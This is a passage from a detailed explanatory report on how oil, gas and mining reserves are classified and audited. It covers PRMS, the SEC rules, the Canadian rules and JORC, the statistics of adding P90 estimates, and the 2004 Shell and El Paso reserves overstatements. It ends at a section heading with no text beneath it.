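An oil company can't be sure whether a project will go ahead or how much oil it would produce. PRMS puts these two uncertainties on separate axes. The vertical axis shows the chance of commerciality, meaning the chance that the company commits to the project and brings it into commercial production. The horizontal axis shows the range of quantities the project could recover, usually as low, best and high estimates.

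| Class | State of the project | Chance of commerciality |
|---|---|---|
| Prospective resources | Nobody has yet discovered the oil | Chance of discovery × chance of development |
| Contingent resources | The company has found oil, but the project is not yet commercial | Chance of development |
| Reserves | The company has found oil and committed to a commercial project | Must be highly certain |

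Suppose a company thinks it has a 25 percent chance of finding oil at a site and, if it finds oil, a 40 percent chance of developing it. The company has prospective resources with a 10 percent chance of commerciality (0.25 × 0.40) and low, best and high estimates of 60, 100 and 150 million barrels if the project goes ahead.

If the company drills and finds oil, the quantities become contingent resources and the chance rises to 40 percent. Drilling would normally change the range too, but suppose it doesn't here. When the company later secures its permits and commits the money, the same 60, 100 and 150 million barrels become reserves. Under PRMS, this last step should not change the range of technically recoverable quantities unless the company has learned something new about the field.

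A company could instead multiply the original 10 percent chance by 100 million barrels and report 10 million. Like an expected-harm figure alone, this would leave out the chance and the size. The site will probably produce nothing, but if it does produce, it will probably yield at least 60 million barrels. The Society of Petroleum Engineers warns against adding reserves to contingent or prospective resources without explaining their different risks.

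When a company wants to claim reserves, PRMS sets numerical tests on the quantity axis, but on the other axis, the project's chance of going ahead, it requires "a high degree of certainty" and a list of evidence. The company must show that it has a feasible development plan and a firm intention to proceed, and that it can reasonably expect to obtain finance, buyers, transport and legal approvals. An outsider with access to the company's files could check most of this evidence without agreeing on whether the chance was 85 or 95 percent.

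The system still contains ambiguities. A speaker at a meeting of the Society of Petroleum Evaluation Engineers (2021) judged that the 2018 revision had clarified some, left others in place and introduced new ones.

### Single values and simulations

Both the US rule and PRMS let companies estimate in either of two ways. In a deterministic estimate, an engineer picks one value for each factor. If the rock volume is equivalent to 1,000 million barrels, pores make up 20 percent of the rock, oil fills 70 percent of the pores and 35 percent of the oil can be recovered, the estimate is 1,000 × 0.20 × 0.70 × 0.35, or 49 million barrels. For a low estimate, the engineer might choose 800 million barrels of rock, 17 percent pore space, 60 percent of it filled with oil and 28 percent recovery, which gives about 23 million barrels.

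In a probabilistic estimate, the engineer gives each factor a range and says how likely the values within it are. A computer draws a value for each factor, multiplies them, and repeats the process thousands of times. The P90 is the quantity that 90 percent of the results equal or exceed.

The low deterministic estimate has no such percentage attached, and it can be far more cautious than it appears. For example, each of the four low values might have a 90 percent chance of being equalled or exceeded. If the factors are independent and follow lognormal distributions with the same proportional spread, the field has about a 99.5 percent chance of yielding at least the product of the low values, because all four factors would seldom turn out badly at once.

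In practice, companies often set proved reserves too high. In the *Excerpt from Current Issues and Rulemaking Projects Outline* (2000), SEC staff observed that many deterministic estimates of proved reserves were median or best estimates, with roughly even odds of being too high. "Proved" could therefore describe a quantity with a 50 percent chance of recovery at one company and a 99 percent chance at another. In its complaint against Shell, the SEC (2004) alleged that the company added the equivalent of more than 1.2 billion barrels to its proved reserves between 1998 and 2001 after telling its operating units to raise proved reserves in mature fields to its "expectation" estimates.

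The 90 percent test reduces this problem only for companies that use probabilities. PRMS states that deterministic estimates have no defined probabilities, but that the two methods should give comparable results for the same project and engineers should be ready to explain any material difference. Probabilistic estimates can also be wrong, because if the engineer chooses ranges that are too narrow, the computer will produce a precise P90 that is too high.

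### Adding up ten fields

Even if every field's estimate is sound, the company's total may not mean what it seems to. Suppose a company has ten fields. The quantity recoverable from each follows a normal distribution with a mean of 100 million barrels and a standard deviation of 30 million, and the fields are independent. In a normal distribution, the P90 lies about 1.28 standard deviations below the mean, so for each field

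P90 = 100 − 1.28 × 30 ≈ 62 million barrels.

Without rounding along the way, the ten P90s add up to about 616 million barrels. But the total from all ten fields has a mean of 1,000 million barrels and a standard deviation of 30 × √10, or about 95 million. Its P90 is therefore

1,000 − 1.28 × 95 ≈ 878 million barrels.

The two figures differ by more than 260 million barrels because fields that produce more than expected tend to offset those that produce less. The total would fall below 616 million only if most of the fields fell short together, and the chance of that is about 1 in 40,000. Adding ten estimates that each have a 90 percent chance of being met therefore gives a total that is almost certain to be met.

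Adding the high estimates, by contrast, gives a total that is too high. The ten P10s add up to about 1,384 million barrels, but the company has a 10 percent chance of recovering at least 1,122 million. In this example, the P50s add up to 1,000 million barrels by either method.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the fields are independent. If they were perfectly correlated, so that a shortfall in one meant a shortfall in all ten, the standard deviation of the total would be 300 million barrels and its P90 would be 616 million, the same as the simple sum. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the P90 would be about 715 million. Real fields may be correlated because they share the same geology or because the same engineers made the same mistake about all of them.

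The SEC requires the simple sum. PRMS also recommends it for reporting beyond the level of a field, property or project, with a warning that total proved reserves may then be "a very conservative estimate". This puts companies with many fields at a disadvantage. A company whose single field had a P90 of 878 million barrels would report 878 million, while the company with ten fields would report 616 million, though each has a 90 percent chance of recovering at least 878 million. Simple addition gives a worse estimate of the total, but it leaves less room for manipulation. If companies could combine their fields statistically, the ten-field company could report anything from 616 to 878 million barrels depending on the correlation it assumed, and investors would have little means of checking that assumption.

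### Canada and the mining codes

Canada instead handles the addition problem by applying the 90, 50 and 10 percent levels to the total a company reports. These levels come from the Canadian Oil and Gas Evaluation Handbook, on which Canada's disclosure rule, National Instrument 51-101, relies. In the ten-field example, the company would have a 90 percent chance of meeting its total if it counted about 88 million barrels from each field, even though each field on its own would have only a 66 percent chance of yielding that much. Canada also requires companies to report probable as well as proved reserves, so investors see more of the range than they do in the United States. Companies must also use forecast prices, so the figures depend on someone's view of future prices.

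Mining companies follow a family of codes that assign no fixed probabilities. The best known is Australasia's JORC Code, named after the Joint Ore Reserves Committee. An international committee called CRIRSCO publishes a template that keeps the national codes consistent. The SEC adopted much the same structure in Subpart 1300 of its Regulation S-K, which mining companies have had to follow since their 2021 financial years.

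These codes first grade how well a company knows the deposit. Drill holes sample only a tiny part of it, so the geologist must judge whether the ore continues from one hole to the next. In the 2012 edition of the JORC Code, the evidence for an inferred resource is enough to imply that the ore is continuous but not to verify it. The evidence for an indicated resource must be good enough to assume continuity between the sampled points, and the evidence for a measured resource must be good enough to confirm that continuity.

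The company then considers what the codes call modifying factors, such as mining methods, costs, prices, permits and environmental limits. If mining would be worthwhile, an indicated resource can become a probable reserve, and a measured resource can become a proved one. If the company has doubts about one of these factors, such as a permit, it can classify a measured resource as a probable reserve instead. It can't convert an inferred resource into reserves until it has better evidence.

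"Probable" thus means something different in mining than in oil. An oil company's probable reserves are the extra barrels between its cautious estimate and its middle one. A mining company's probable reserves are ore that it expects to mine but knows less well than its proved ore. Applying the 50 percent test from the oil rules to a gold mine would therefore be a mistake.

The mining categories suit a field where the main evidence is the spacing and quality of samples, and where another geologist can inspect the same drill results and dispute the grade. Their drawback is that "assume" and "confirm" do not imply any particular error rate. If a company made 100 independent P90 estimates and fell short on 40 of them, investors would have good reason to think it was overconfident. The same record for indicated resources would look bad, but the code doesn't specify how many shortfalls are too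 many.

### How certain is "reasonably certain"?

Before 2008, oil companies complained that the US rule was too rigid. It required reasonable certainty for undrilled locations next to a producing well, but "certainty" for locations farther away. In 2000 guidance, the SEC staff stressed that the test for farther locations contained "no mitigating modifier for the word certainty". The staff did not accept seismic surveys alone as evidence that oil could be produced continuously across a reservoir, and they regarded computer simulations of new reservoirs with only a few wells as speculative.

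Cambridge Energy Research Associates, a consultancy, argued in 2005 that the SEC had moved from reasonable certainty towards "absolute certainty", and that its advice to individual companies had become general rules without public consultation. In a letter urging the SEC to rewrite its definition, Goldstein (2008) quoted the study and a 2003 complaint from ExxonMobil that staff guidance could in effect amend the regulation. These critics had interests of their own. ExxonMobil, BP and Chevron were among the study's more than thirty sponsors, and Goldstein was a lawyer for the former chairman of Shell, which had reclassified more than a fifth of its proved reserves in 2004.

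The documents support part of the criticism. For locations next to a well, the rule required only reasonable certainty, but the staff wanted "conclusive, unambiguous technical data", which is stricter than the rule's wording suggests. For distant locations, the staff were reading the rule literally, since it did say "certainty". In a 2003 letter to Shell, which Goldstein also quotes, an SEC official defended the agency's separate definitions by saying that they existed to protect American investors, while the industry's were guidelines for companies to use at their discretion.

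Strict rules about evidence had not made the figures reliably cautious, however. The same staff who rejected seismic data also found best estimates labelled as proved. A company could follow every rule on where it counted oil and still overestimate how much of that oil it would recover.

The 2008 changes addressed most of the complaints. Reasonable certainty became the single standard for all proved reserves, whatever their distance from a well. Companies could rely on any technology that had given consistent and repeatable results in field tests in the same or a similar formation. They could also count oil from sources such as oil sands, and disclose probable and possible reserves, which the old rule had barred from SEC filings. The law firm Davis Polk told clients in *SEC Finalizes Revisions to Oil and Gas Requirements* (2009) that many of the changes gave companies "greater latitude" to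 classify reserves as proved.

That latitude made the evidence behind the label harder to compare. The SEC had proposed counting a technology as reliable only if it led to correct conclusions at least 90 percent of the time, but dropped the number after companies and professional bodies objected that they would struggle to verify it. It also dropped a requirement that the technology be widely accepted, because this would have excluded methods that companies had developed privately. A company must now document why its methods are reliable and show the SEC if asked, but the public gets only a short summary. Two companies can therefore use different methods to classify their reserves as proved, and investors can't examine those methods in detail.

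### One field, several figures

The SEC borrowed much of its 2008 wording from PRMS, but the systems still differ:

| | US oil and gas rule | PRMS | Canada | Mining codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Average over the past 12 months | Usually the company's forecast | Forecast | One the estimator can justify |
| Main estimates | Proved; probable and possible are optional | Low, best and high | Proved and probable | Resources and reserves |
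| Probability tests | 90, 50 and 10 percent | 90, 50 and 10 percent | 90, 50 and 10 percent, for the reported total | None |

These differences can have a large effect. Suppose the field with low, best and high estimates of 60, 100 and 150 million barrels will cost $3.9 billion to develop and run, however much it produces. Oil has averaged $60 a barrel over the past year, but the company expects $75. This example ignores taxes and royalties and assumes that the company will accept any profit.

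At the US rule's price of $60, the low estimate would bring in $3.6 billion, less than the cost, so the field has no proved reserves. The best estimate would be profitable, but the SEC's staff allow companies to disclose probable reserves without proved ones only in exceptional cases. The field might therefore not appear in the US figures.

At the company's forecast of $75 a barrel, the low estimate would bring in $4.5 billion, so under PRMS or the Canadian rule the field could have 60 million barrels of proved reserves and 40 million of probable reserves. Even if the company forecast only $60 a barrel, PRMS would allow it to record 100 million barrels of proved plus probable reserves, none of them proved, because PRMS uses the best estimate to test whether a project is commercial.

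The figures can also change without new geological information. Once the company has spent $1 billion on development, only $2.9 billion of costs remain, and producing the low estimate would be profitable at $60 a barrel. The company can then add 60 million barrels of proved reserves under the US rule, though it expects to recover the same amount of oil as before.

The systems can also treat the same field differently because of timing. If the company decides to start the project in seven years because it has better uses for its money now, the US rule will normally exclude the field. PRMS also recommends starting within five years, but permits a longer delay for market or strategic reasons if the company documents its justification.

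Some of these differences arose because the industry developed differently from place to place. A 2018 presentation to the Society of Petroleum Evaluation Engineers quoted industry guidelines that attributed them to onshore and offshore conditions, the size of leases and discoveries, and local reporting rules. Others reflect each system's purpose. PRMS helps companies decide which projects to pursue, so it uses the prices they expect, while the SEC wants investors to be able to compare companies. The Society of Petroleum Engineers' *Petroleum Reserves and Resources Definitions* provides a document that maps many agencies' definitions onto one another, so readers can at least see where they differ.

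The SEC treats mining and oil companies differently. A mining company must disclose material mineral resources that don't yet qualify as reserves, but an oil company with a discovery at the same stage must leave the quantity out of its SEC filings unless foreign or state law requires its disclosure.

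## Which failures shaped the reserves rules, and what went wrong at Shell?

Mining scandals helped produce the Australian and Canadian reporting codes. The US oil and gas rule grew out of energy policy rather than a reserves scandal. The biggest scandal came 25 years after that rule, when Shell announced in 2004 that almost a quarter of its proved reserves did not meet the SEC's definition.

### Poseidon and Bre-X

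In the late 1960s the Vietnam War raised demand for nickel, and a strike at Inco, a large Canadian supplier, cut supply. In the autumn of 1969 the Australian company Poseidon announced that it had found ore containing 3.56 percent nickel, according to Geology for Investors. Its shares rose from about A$1 to A$280 within months and then collapsed, along with those of many other exploration companies.

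The Melbourne Stock Exchange and the Australian government asked the mining industry's council to fix the reporting problems, according to CRIRSCO's *2011 JORC review* (2024). The council formed the committee that became JORC, which has existed since 1971. In its own history, JORC calls the aftermath of the bubble an "opportunity to self-regulate". The committee's first publication, in 1972, already included the idea of a competent person who takes responsibility for an estimate.

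But for the next 17 years, JORC's recommendations were only guidelines. In February 1989 the Australian Stock Exchange wrote the first JORC Code into its listing rules, and the mining engineers' professional institute made it binding on members. JORC thinks the code succeeded mainly because it was compulsory. Poseidon explains why Australia had a committee drafting standards, but it doesn't explain well why the standards became compulsory in 1989 rather than in 1972.

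In Canada, the rule followed the scandal much sooner. Bre-X, a Calgary company, claimed to have found one of the world's largest gold deposits at Busang in Indonesia. In 1997 independent drilling found almost no gold there, and investigators concluded that someone had been adding gold to the rock samples. The Toronto Stock Exchange and Ontario's securities regulator set up a task force on mining standards, and in 2001 Canadian regulators introduced National Instrument 43-101, which governs what mining companies disclose about their deposits.

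Bre-X very probably hastened the Canadian rule, but Canada could draw on Australia's JORC code for the rule's contents. *Independently certified industry specific disclosures to the capital market*, a paper on the website of the IFRS Foundation, which oversees international accounting standards, describes the Australian code as a pioneering step that Canada and South Africa soon followed. Better categories alone would not have stopped the fraud, because a geologist who applied JORC's definitions perfectly to the Busang samples would still have reported a huge deposit.

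### A rule with no reserves scandal behind it

After the Arab oil embargo of 1973–74, the US government wanted better figures on the country's oil and gas. A 1974 act required the Federal Energy Administration to analyse national reserves independently, which it did in its *Final Report on Oil and Gas Resources, Reserves, and Productive Capacities* (1975). In December 1975 Congress gave the SEC two years to develop accounting practices for oil and gas producers. The purpose, according to the law's text in OpenJurist's *42 USC 6383*, was "developing a reliable energy data base", and the data had to include companies' reserves.

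The dispute that followed was over how to account for the cost of dry wells. Suppose a company drills ten exploration wells at $10 million each and two of them find oil. Under the "successful efforts" method, it deducts the $80 million spent on the dry wells from its profits immediately. Under the "full cost" method, it treats the whole $100 million as an asset and deducts it gradually as it produces oil. Roughly half the industry used each method.

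In December 1977 the Financial Accounting Standards Board, the private body that sets US accounting standards, chose the successful efforts method. Small producers protested that this would make their earnings lower and more volatile, and they enlisted Congress and two federal agencies. In August 1978 the SEC overruled the board and allowed both methods, as the SEC Historical Society recounts.

As part of the same work, the SEC adopted the Department of Energy's definition of proved reserves, which drew on those of the Society of Petroleum Engineers and the wider industry, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Possible Revisions to the Disclosure Requirements* (2007). Shell's American company was already using very similar wording. It calculated depletion from quantities that data showed "with reasonable certainty" to be recoverable under existing conditions, according to Staats (1977),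 *Survey of Accounting Practices Used by the Petroleum Industry*. Part of the group was therefore familiar with this phrase, which later got Shell into trouble, before it became law.

### Shell's corrected figures

In 2004 Shell had two parent companies, one Dutch and one British, and a joint Committee of Managing Directors ran the group. On 9 January Shell announced that it would remove 3.9 billion barrels of oil equivalent, a unit that includes gas, from its proved reserves. Further reviews raised the reduction to 4.47 billion barrels, about 23 percent of the proved reserves it had reported for the end of 2002.

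The SEC's *Order Instituting Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2004) lists the corrections by year. A company's replacement ratio is the amount it adds to its proved reserves in a year divided by the amount it produces that year, so a ratio of 100 percent means it has replaced what it produced.

| Year | Overstatement, billion barrels | Share of reported proved reserves | Replacement ratio, reported | Replacement ratio, corrected |
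|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 3.13 | 16% | — | — |
| 1998 | 3.78 | 18% | 182% | 134% |
| 1999 | 4.58 | 23% | 56% | −5% |
| 2000 | 4.84 | 25% | 69% | 50% |
| 2001 | 4.53 | 24% | 74% | 97% |
| 2002 | 4.47 | 23% | 117% | 121% |
| 2003 | — | — | — | 63% |

The ratio for the three years to 2000 fell from 102 to 60 percent, and the ratio for the five years to 2002 fell from 100 to about 80 percent. Shell had told investors that it had replaced all the reserves it produced over those five years, when it had replaced only about four barrels in every five.

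In 2001 and 2002, however, the corrected ratios are higher than the reported ones. The ratio measures the change in reserves during a year, so an overstatement inflates it only while the overstatement is growing. Shell's overstatement grew until 2000 and then shrank slightly. If a company overstates its reserves by the same amount every year, its replacement ratio will be correct, and investors who watch only that ratio will not detect the overstatement.

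The same arithmetic makes it painful for a company to correct itself. In 1999 the overstatement grew by 0.80 billion barrels and the reported ratio was 61 percentage points too high, which implies that Shell produced about 1.3 billion barrels that year (0.80 ÷ 0.61). At that rate, removing all 4.47 billion overstated barrels in one year would have lowered that year's ratio by more than 300 percentage points.

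The correction reduced the estimated value of Shell's reserves by a smaller percentage than their volume. Oil companies must publish a "standardised measure", the present value of future cash flows from proved reserves under a set formula. Shell's fell by $6.6 billion for 2002, or 9 percent, while the number of barrels fell by 23 percent. Many of the doubtful barrels were in fields that Shell had not developed, and the formula gives less weight to income further in the future.

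### How doubtful barrels got in

In 1997, after Shell's replacement ratio had lagged behind its competitors' for several years, its exploration and production division asked an internal team whether the company was being too conservative. The team found that Shell was more cautious than its competitors about oil that existing wells could reach, but quicker to count oil that would need new wells.

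The team considered switching every field to deterministic estimates, which Shell's American competitors used. It wrote that this was the only way to produce directly comparable figures. But it expected losses elsewhere to offset some or all of the gains from existing wells, so the total might hardly rise.

Shell therefore switched to "expectation" estimates only for its mature fields, where the change would raise the figures, and continued to use probabilities for the others. Some units, particularly in Nigeria, raised their figures without the detailed analysis needed to support the increase.

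The new method supplied nearly 40 percent of the proved reserves that Shell added in 1998. Shell disclosed the change in its annual report in one sentence: "Estimation methods have been refined during 1998." An investor who saw a replacement ratio of 182 percent could not tell how much of it came from new oil and how much from the new method. Some of the increase from the new method was apparently legitimate, because the method accounted for about 70 percentage points of the ratio and the later correction removed only 48.

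Shell's internal guidelines were also looser than the SEC's rule. For fields in undeveloped regions, they required neither a market for the gas nor a commitment from Shell to develop the field. In 1997 Shell counted more than 550 million barrels from Gorgon, a gas field off north-west Australia, because a possible buyer had shown interest. Shell had no sales contract, no firm development plan and no final investment decision.

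The Asian economic crisis then delayed whatever demand there had been for Gorgon's gas. In 1999 the field's operator found evidence of more gas, but Shell didn't count the extra gas because there was no market for it. Shell still counted the original 550 million barrels, although there was no market for them either. Shell also learned that none of its partners in Gorgon had counted any of the gas as proved.

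### Why they stayed in

Shell's guidelines told staff to "exert caution" before removing reserves, to limit fluctuations from year to year. In September 2002 the official who coordinated the group's reserves decided that Gorgon should stay unless it became "absolutely clear" that Shell would not develop it in a reasonable time. This reversed the burden of proof in the SEC's rule, which required reasonable certainty that Shell would recover the gas. Staff were calling Gorgon "dodgy" by that December.

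Shell hoped that new discoveries would offset the removals. In 2000 regional managers told the Australian business to look at removing Gorgon gradually as reserves from another gas field, Sunrise, replaced it, but the replacement never materialised. One official later said that Gorgon had been "too big to swallow", according to the investigation summary in *The report to the Group Audit Committee and the reserves recategorisation review* (Shell, 2004). Shell produced 1.3 billion barrels a year, so removing Gorgon would have lowered the annual replacement ratio by about 40 points.

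In Nigeria, Shell could justify its proved reserves only if production rose steeply before its licences expired. That increase depended on a more stable economy and larger production quotas, but the rule required companies to assume existing conditions. In January 2000, a presentation warned managers that more than 600 million barrels might depend on forecasts that seemed to have been "reverse engineered" to support the reserves figure. The managers stopped adding reserves in Nigeria but removed none. The same presentation put Shell's 1999 reserves replacement ratio at 37 percent. The managers rejected that figure, and Shell reported 56 percent.

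In late 2002 and early 2003, Nigerian and American lawyers gave Shell some support for its Nigerian reserves by advising that it had the equivalent of a legal right to extend its licences. But that right did not justify reporting reserves that had no adequate project behind them. In 2003 an internal review found that about 750 million barrels of the reported reserves had no supporting project in the business plan, and then that another 800 million barrels came from projects that were not far enough advanced.

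In Oman, Shell used the 1998 method to add 251 million barrels to its reserves at the end of 2000. Production began to drop steeply within months. Shell encouraged the local company to adopt an "aspirational" forecast and kept the reserves on its books, even though producing them would require output to stay level until the licence ended in 2012. It eventually removed 393 million barrels, of which 249 million were not tied to any identified project.

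### One part-time auditor

Shell relied on local staff to classify reserves and on a group auditor to check their work. The auditor was a retired Shell engineer who worked part-time with no staff. He visited each operating unit at intervals of four years or more, had no power to make anyone comply, and reported to the managers whose figures he was auditing. From January 1999 until September 2003 he gave no "unsatisfactory" ratings.

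The SEC found that the auditor sometimes helped to keep doubtful reserves on the books. He advised some local managers to submit development plans that Shell was unlikely to carry out, solely to support the reserves figure. But he also noticed serious problems, warning about Nigeria in three consecutive annual reports and writing in January 2002 that Shell's practice for new fields was sometimes too lenient. He later reflected that being more forceful would probably have cost him his job. Shell was already ignoring the errors he had found, though an auditor with better training might have found more.

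### What the executives knew

In February 2002 Shell's Committee of Managing Directors received a note warning that 2.3 billion barrels of reserves, about half of what Shell eventually removed, might not comply with the SEC's rules. About 1 billion were in projects that faced environmental, political or commercial obstacles, and 1.3 billion might not be produced before Shell's licences expired. The note did not recommend removing any of these barrels.

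Walter van de Vijver, who ran exploration and production, argued repeatedly that the division had been too aggressive under his predecessor, Sir Philip Watts, who was by then chairman of the committee. In May 2002 Watts urged him to leave "no stone unturned" in getting the year's replacement ratio above 100 percent. That September Shell added 380 million barrels from Kashagan, a field in Kazakhstan, although it did not expect to make an investment decision before 2003. The addition raised the 2002 ratio by about 26 percent.

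In 2003 managers were reassured that Shell had never counted the gas it burned as fuel on site. They thought this gas, equivalent to about 1 billion barrels of oil, might offset most of the doubtful reserves. On 20 October a note lowered the estimate to 300 million barrels. The next day, staff briefed the board's audit committee without mentioning the lower estimate or a new audit that had rated Nigeria's reserves reporting "unsatisfactory".

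On 9 November van de Vijver wrote to Watts that he was "becoming sick and tired about lying" about the reserves. On 2 December his staff told him in a memo that Shell had to tell investors without delay if management accepted that the figures were materially wrong. He replied that the memo was "absolute dynamite" and "needs to be destroyed". Shell's lawyers made sure copies survived, and the company made its first announcement five weeks later.

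These messages come from an investigation that the audit committee commissioned from the law firm Davis Polk. The firm interviewed more than 90 people, though not under oath, and could not compel former employees to take part. It concluded that van de Vijver had been largely right about the reserves, but that Shell's leaders had treated the issue mainly as a business problem rather than a failure to inform the market.

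Watts maintained that people had acted in good faith on the interpretations used at the time. In Mondaq's *Letter from Sir Philiip Watts to the FSA* (2004), his lawyers also complained that the UK regulator had identified and prejudiced him in its findings without letting him respond.

### Penalties and remedies

Watts and van de Vijver resigned in March 2004 at the boards' request, and the chief financial officer, Judith Boynton, stepped aside in April. In August Shell agreed to pay $120 million to the SEC and £17 million to the UK's Financial Services Authority, without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. It also promised to spend $5 million on a compliance programme.

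The first announcement had cut the British parent's market value by about £2.9 billion in a day, about 170 times the UK fine, according to Mondo Visione's *UK’s Financial Services Authority Fines Shell £17,000,000 For Market Abuse* (2004). Shareholders bore both losses, but in 2010 the SEC began distributing about $113.5 million from the US settlement to some investors, according to NYU Law's *Royal Dutch Petroleum Company*. The UK regulator closed its enquiries into individuals without taking action, according to Mondo Visione's *UK's Financial Services Authority Closes Enquiries Into Shell Individuals* (2005).

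Shell's remedies closely matched the failures. It rewrote its guidelines and, from September 2003, required a final investment decision before counting reserves from significant projects. It moved the reserves auditor out of the production business, gave the role more staff, hired outside experts and planned to audit every major unit each year. It also required the managing directors to approve the figures.

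Davis Polk also recommended removing reserves targets from the "scorecards" that affected pay. It considered the amount of money at stake irrelevant because staff had come to believe that the targets influenced decisions.

### Why the SEC could make its case

Shell settled, so no court tested the evidence. But the SEC had a strong case, mainly because it could compare what Shell had published with a legal definition. For Gorgon, the SEC could point out that Shell had no contract, plan or investment decision when it called the gas proved. The SEC did not need to show that the gas was missing or that Shell would never sell it.

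Shell still expected to produce most of the oil and gas it had removed from its proved reserves. An executive said in April 2004 that about 85 percent of it would become proved within ten years. That may have reassured investors about the company's future, but it did not rebut the charge, because Shell had claimed that the reserves were already proved.

The definition was less decisive about geology, because two competent engineers could disagree about a seismic survey but hardly about whether Shell had signed a sales contract. In April 2004 Shell removed another 0.3 billion barrels, mostly because of how it had applied technical data, and noted that reasonable certainty in such cases remained "a subjective assessment".

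To establish fraud, the SEC also had to show that Shell had acted intentionally or with severe recklessness, and the internal warnings were evidence of that. The warnings cast doubt on Shell's public explanation too. In February 2004 van de Vijver told analysts that reviews in Nigeria and Oman in 2003 had triggered the correction, but in December 2003 he had written to colleagues that he thought they had known "much earlier".

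The rules on accurate records and adequate internal controls did not require proof of intent, so Shell could have broken the law through its weak auditing even if every executive had believed the figures.

A regulator would find it much harder to challenge an AI developer's "very low" rating this way, even if internal messages showed that staff were worried, because "very low" has no definition to compare the rating with.

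### El Paso had the right manual

In February 2004, five weeks after Shell's announcement, the US energy company El Paso cut its proved reserves by about 35 percent of the total it had reported for the end of 2002. *El Paso slashes its reserves estimates by 41%* (Dittrick, 2004) gives a higher percentage because it compares the same cut with the reserves El Paso would otherwise have had at the end of 2003. El Paso's later restatement reduced shareholders' equity by $1.7 billion.

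El Paso's manual included a copy of the SEC's rule, whereas Shell's guidelines had departed from it. El Paso held training workshops and had an outside engineering firm review its reserves every year. District vice presidents certified that their estimates met the SEC's definition. The SEC (2008) alleged in its complaint against El Paso that these certificates were false, and that managers had counted oil and gas without enough data and ignored bad drilling results.

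A change in who certified the reserves may have mattered more than the manual. At Coastal, which El Paso acquired in 2001, a separate group of engineers with no operational duties had certified them. After the merger, El Paso gave that job to the vice presidents who ran the districts and were under pressure to maximise reserves. In July 2008, the SEC announced a settlement in which five former executives agreed to pay fines of between $40,000 and $75,000, without admitting or denying the allegations (SEC, 2008).

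### Did the rules need a scandal?

The definition of proved reserves was already 25 years old at the time of the Shell and El Paso scandals, and Shell had failed to follow the staff guidance of 2000 and 2001. The scandals led the SEC to enforce the existing rule and the companies to repair their controls.

It is harder to tell whether they also led to the SEC's new rule of 2008. *US, UK regulators confirm Shell reserves settlement; investigations linger* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reported that when Shell settled, the SEC did not say whether it would change its requirements, though some observers thought critics in Congress might force it to. When the SEC reopened the question in 2007, it cited new technology, changes in the market and complaints that its rules had fallen behind the industry. It then relaxed several tests, which would be an odd response to companies overstating their reserves.

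One part of the 2008 rule, the five-year limit on undrilled locations, does look like a response to cases such as Gorgon. In 2007 the SEC had noted concerns that companies were keeping undeveloped reserves on their books for long periods without acting on them, and it cited a trade article from May 2004. The timing suggests a link to Shell, but the SEC did not mention the company when it noted these concerns.

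The evidence that reform needs a scandal comes mainly from mining, where Poseidon and Bre-X gave exchanges and regulators a reason to act and the industry a reason to accept reform. The 1978 oil and gas rule is a clear counterexample because it followed an embargo rather than a reserves scandal, but the embargo was still a crisis. These cases are consistent with the view that governments need some kind of shock before they impose common definitions. They can't establish it, because a sample of successful reforms leaves out the scandals that changed nothing.

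Regulators could also borrow existing definitions after a shock instead of writing new ones. The SEC borrowed from the industry in 1978, and Canada had the Australian code to draw on after Bre-X. Rules did not always come fastest after a scandal. Australia took almost twenty years after Poseidon to make its code binding, and Canada took about four years after Bre-X. The SEC had its rule less than three years after Congress passed the 1975 act, which set a deadline.

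## Who checks reserves figures, and how accurate are they?

Shell's main internal check on its reserves was a part-time auditor who reported to the managers he was auditing. Canada now requires most oil companies to hire outsiders who report to the board. The United States lets companies decide whether to hire outsiders, but requires them to describe their checks. Its regulator sends them public letters when the figures look doubtful.

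### From the engineer to the board

In Canada, a qualified evaluator or auditor must prepare or audit every published reserves estimate. The Ontario Securities Commission's *National Instrument 51-101 Standards of Disclosure for Oil and Gas Activities* (2023) requires them to have experience suited to the particular reserves and to belong to a professional organisation that holds its members to standards of competence and ethics and can suspend or expel them. An engineer who signs a reckless estimate can therefore lose the right to sign others. Canada's mining rule also relies on a qualified person, whose responsibility can extend to news releases and websites, according to *Understanding NI 43-101*, a guide from the country's mining institute, CIM.

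The oil company must also appoint independent evaluators or auditors, who together must evaluate or audit at least 75 percent of the value of its proved and probable reserves and review the rest. Before approving the figures, the board must meet them and ask whether anything restricted their work. If the company wants to replace one of them, the board must find out why and whether that person had a dispute with management. The chief executive, another officer and two directors then sign a separate report. Regulators can grant exemptions. In 2015 they repealed a separate section on the evaluator's consent, but the evaluator still has to sign.

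When the SEC rewrote its rules in 2008, it asked whether it should require independent evaluation too. Most commenters opposed this, arguing that a large company's own engineers knew its fields better and that too few qualified outsiders were available to do the work. The SEC agreed. Its list of commenters who opposed the requirement includes Shell and a "W. van de Vijver", presumably the executive who had written that he was tired of lying about Shell's reserves.

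The SEC instead made companies disclose their internal controls and the qualifications of the person mainly responsible for overseeing the estimates. The rule sets no minimum qualifications, and the SEC dropped a proposed list of them because licensing differs so much between countries.

If an American company says that outsiders prepared or audited its reserves estimates, it must publish their signed report. If it uses the report in a registration statement for selling securities, it must also file their consent. An audit involves less work than a full evaluation. Under the eCFR definition, the auditor reviews "certain of the pertinent facts" and gives an opinion on whether someone else's estimate is reasonable. The SEC considered an 80 percent minimum for how much an audit must examine, but only required companies to disclose the percentage.

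| Check | Canada | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Estimator's qualifications | Membership of a body that can expel | Company describes them |
| Independent evaluation or audit | At least 75 percent of value | Optional |
| Internal controls | Board must review the procedures | Company must describe them |
| Signatures on the reserves reports | Evaluator or auditor, two officers, two directors | Outside evaluator or auditor, if the company cites one |

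### Letters from the SEC

SEC staff check the figures again after publication. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after the Enron accounting scandal, put listed companies on a three-year review cycle, according to Fitzgerald (2012), a presentation from the reserves consultancy Ryder Scott. When the staff find something doubtful, they send a comment letter, and the company must answer or amend its filing. According to the lawyer Marc Folladori, the SEC has published these exchanges since August 2004, at least 20 business days after each review ends.

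*SEC Staff Comments on Reserves and Related Disclosures* (Folladori, 2011) lists problems that SEC staff raised after the 2008 rules took effect, including missing qualifications, outside reports that disagreed with companies' own estimates, and "mathematically impossible" rates of developing undrilled reserves.

A company may dispute a comment letter, since it is not a ruling, but the company is still liable for what it publishes. Investors who lose money can recover some of it if they prove that important information was incomplete or inaccurate (Hodgin, 2023). The SEC can also bring a case for fraud or weak controls, as it did against Shell.

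### Eighty-three wells planned, seven drilled

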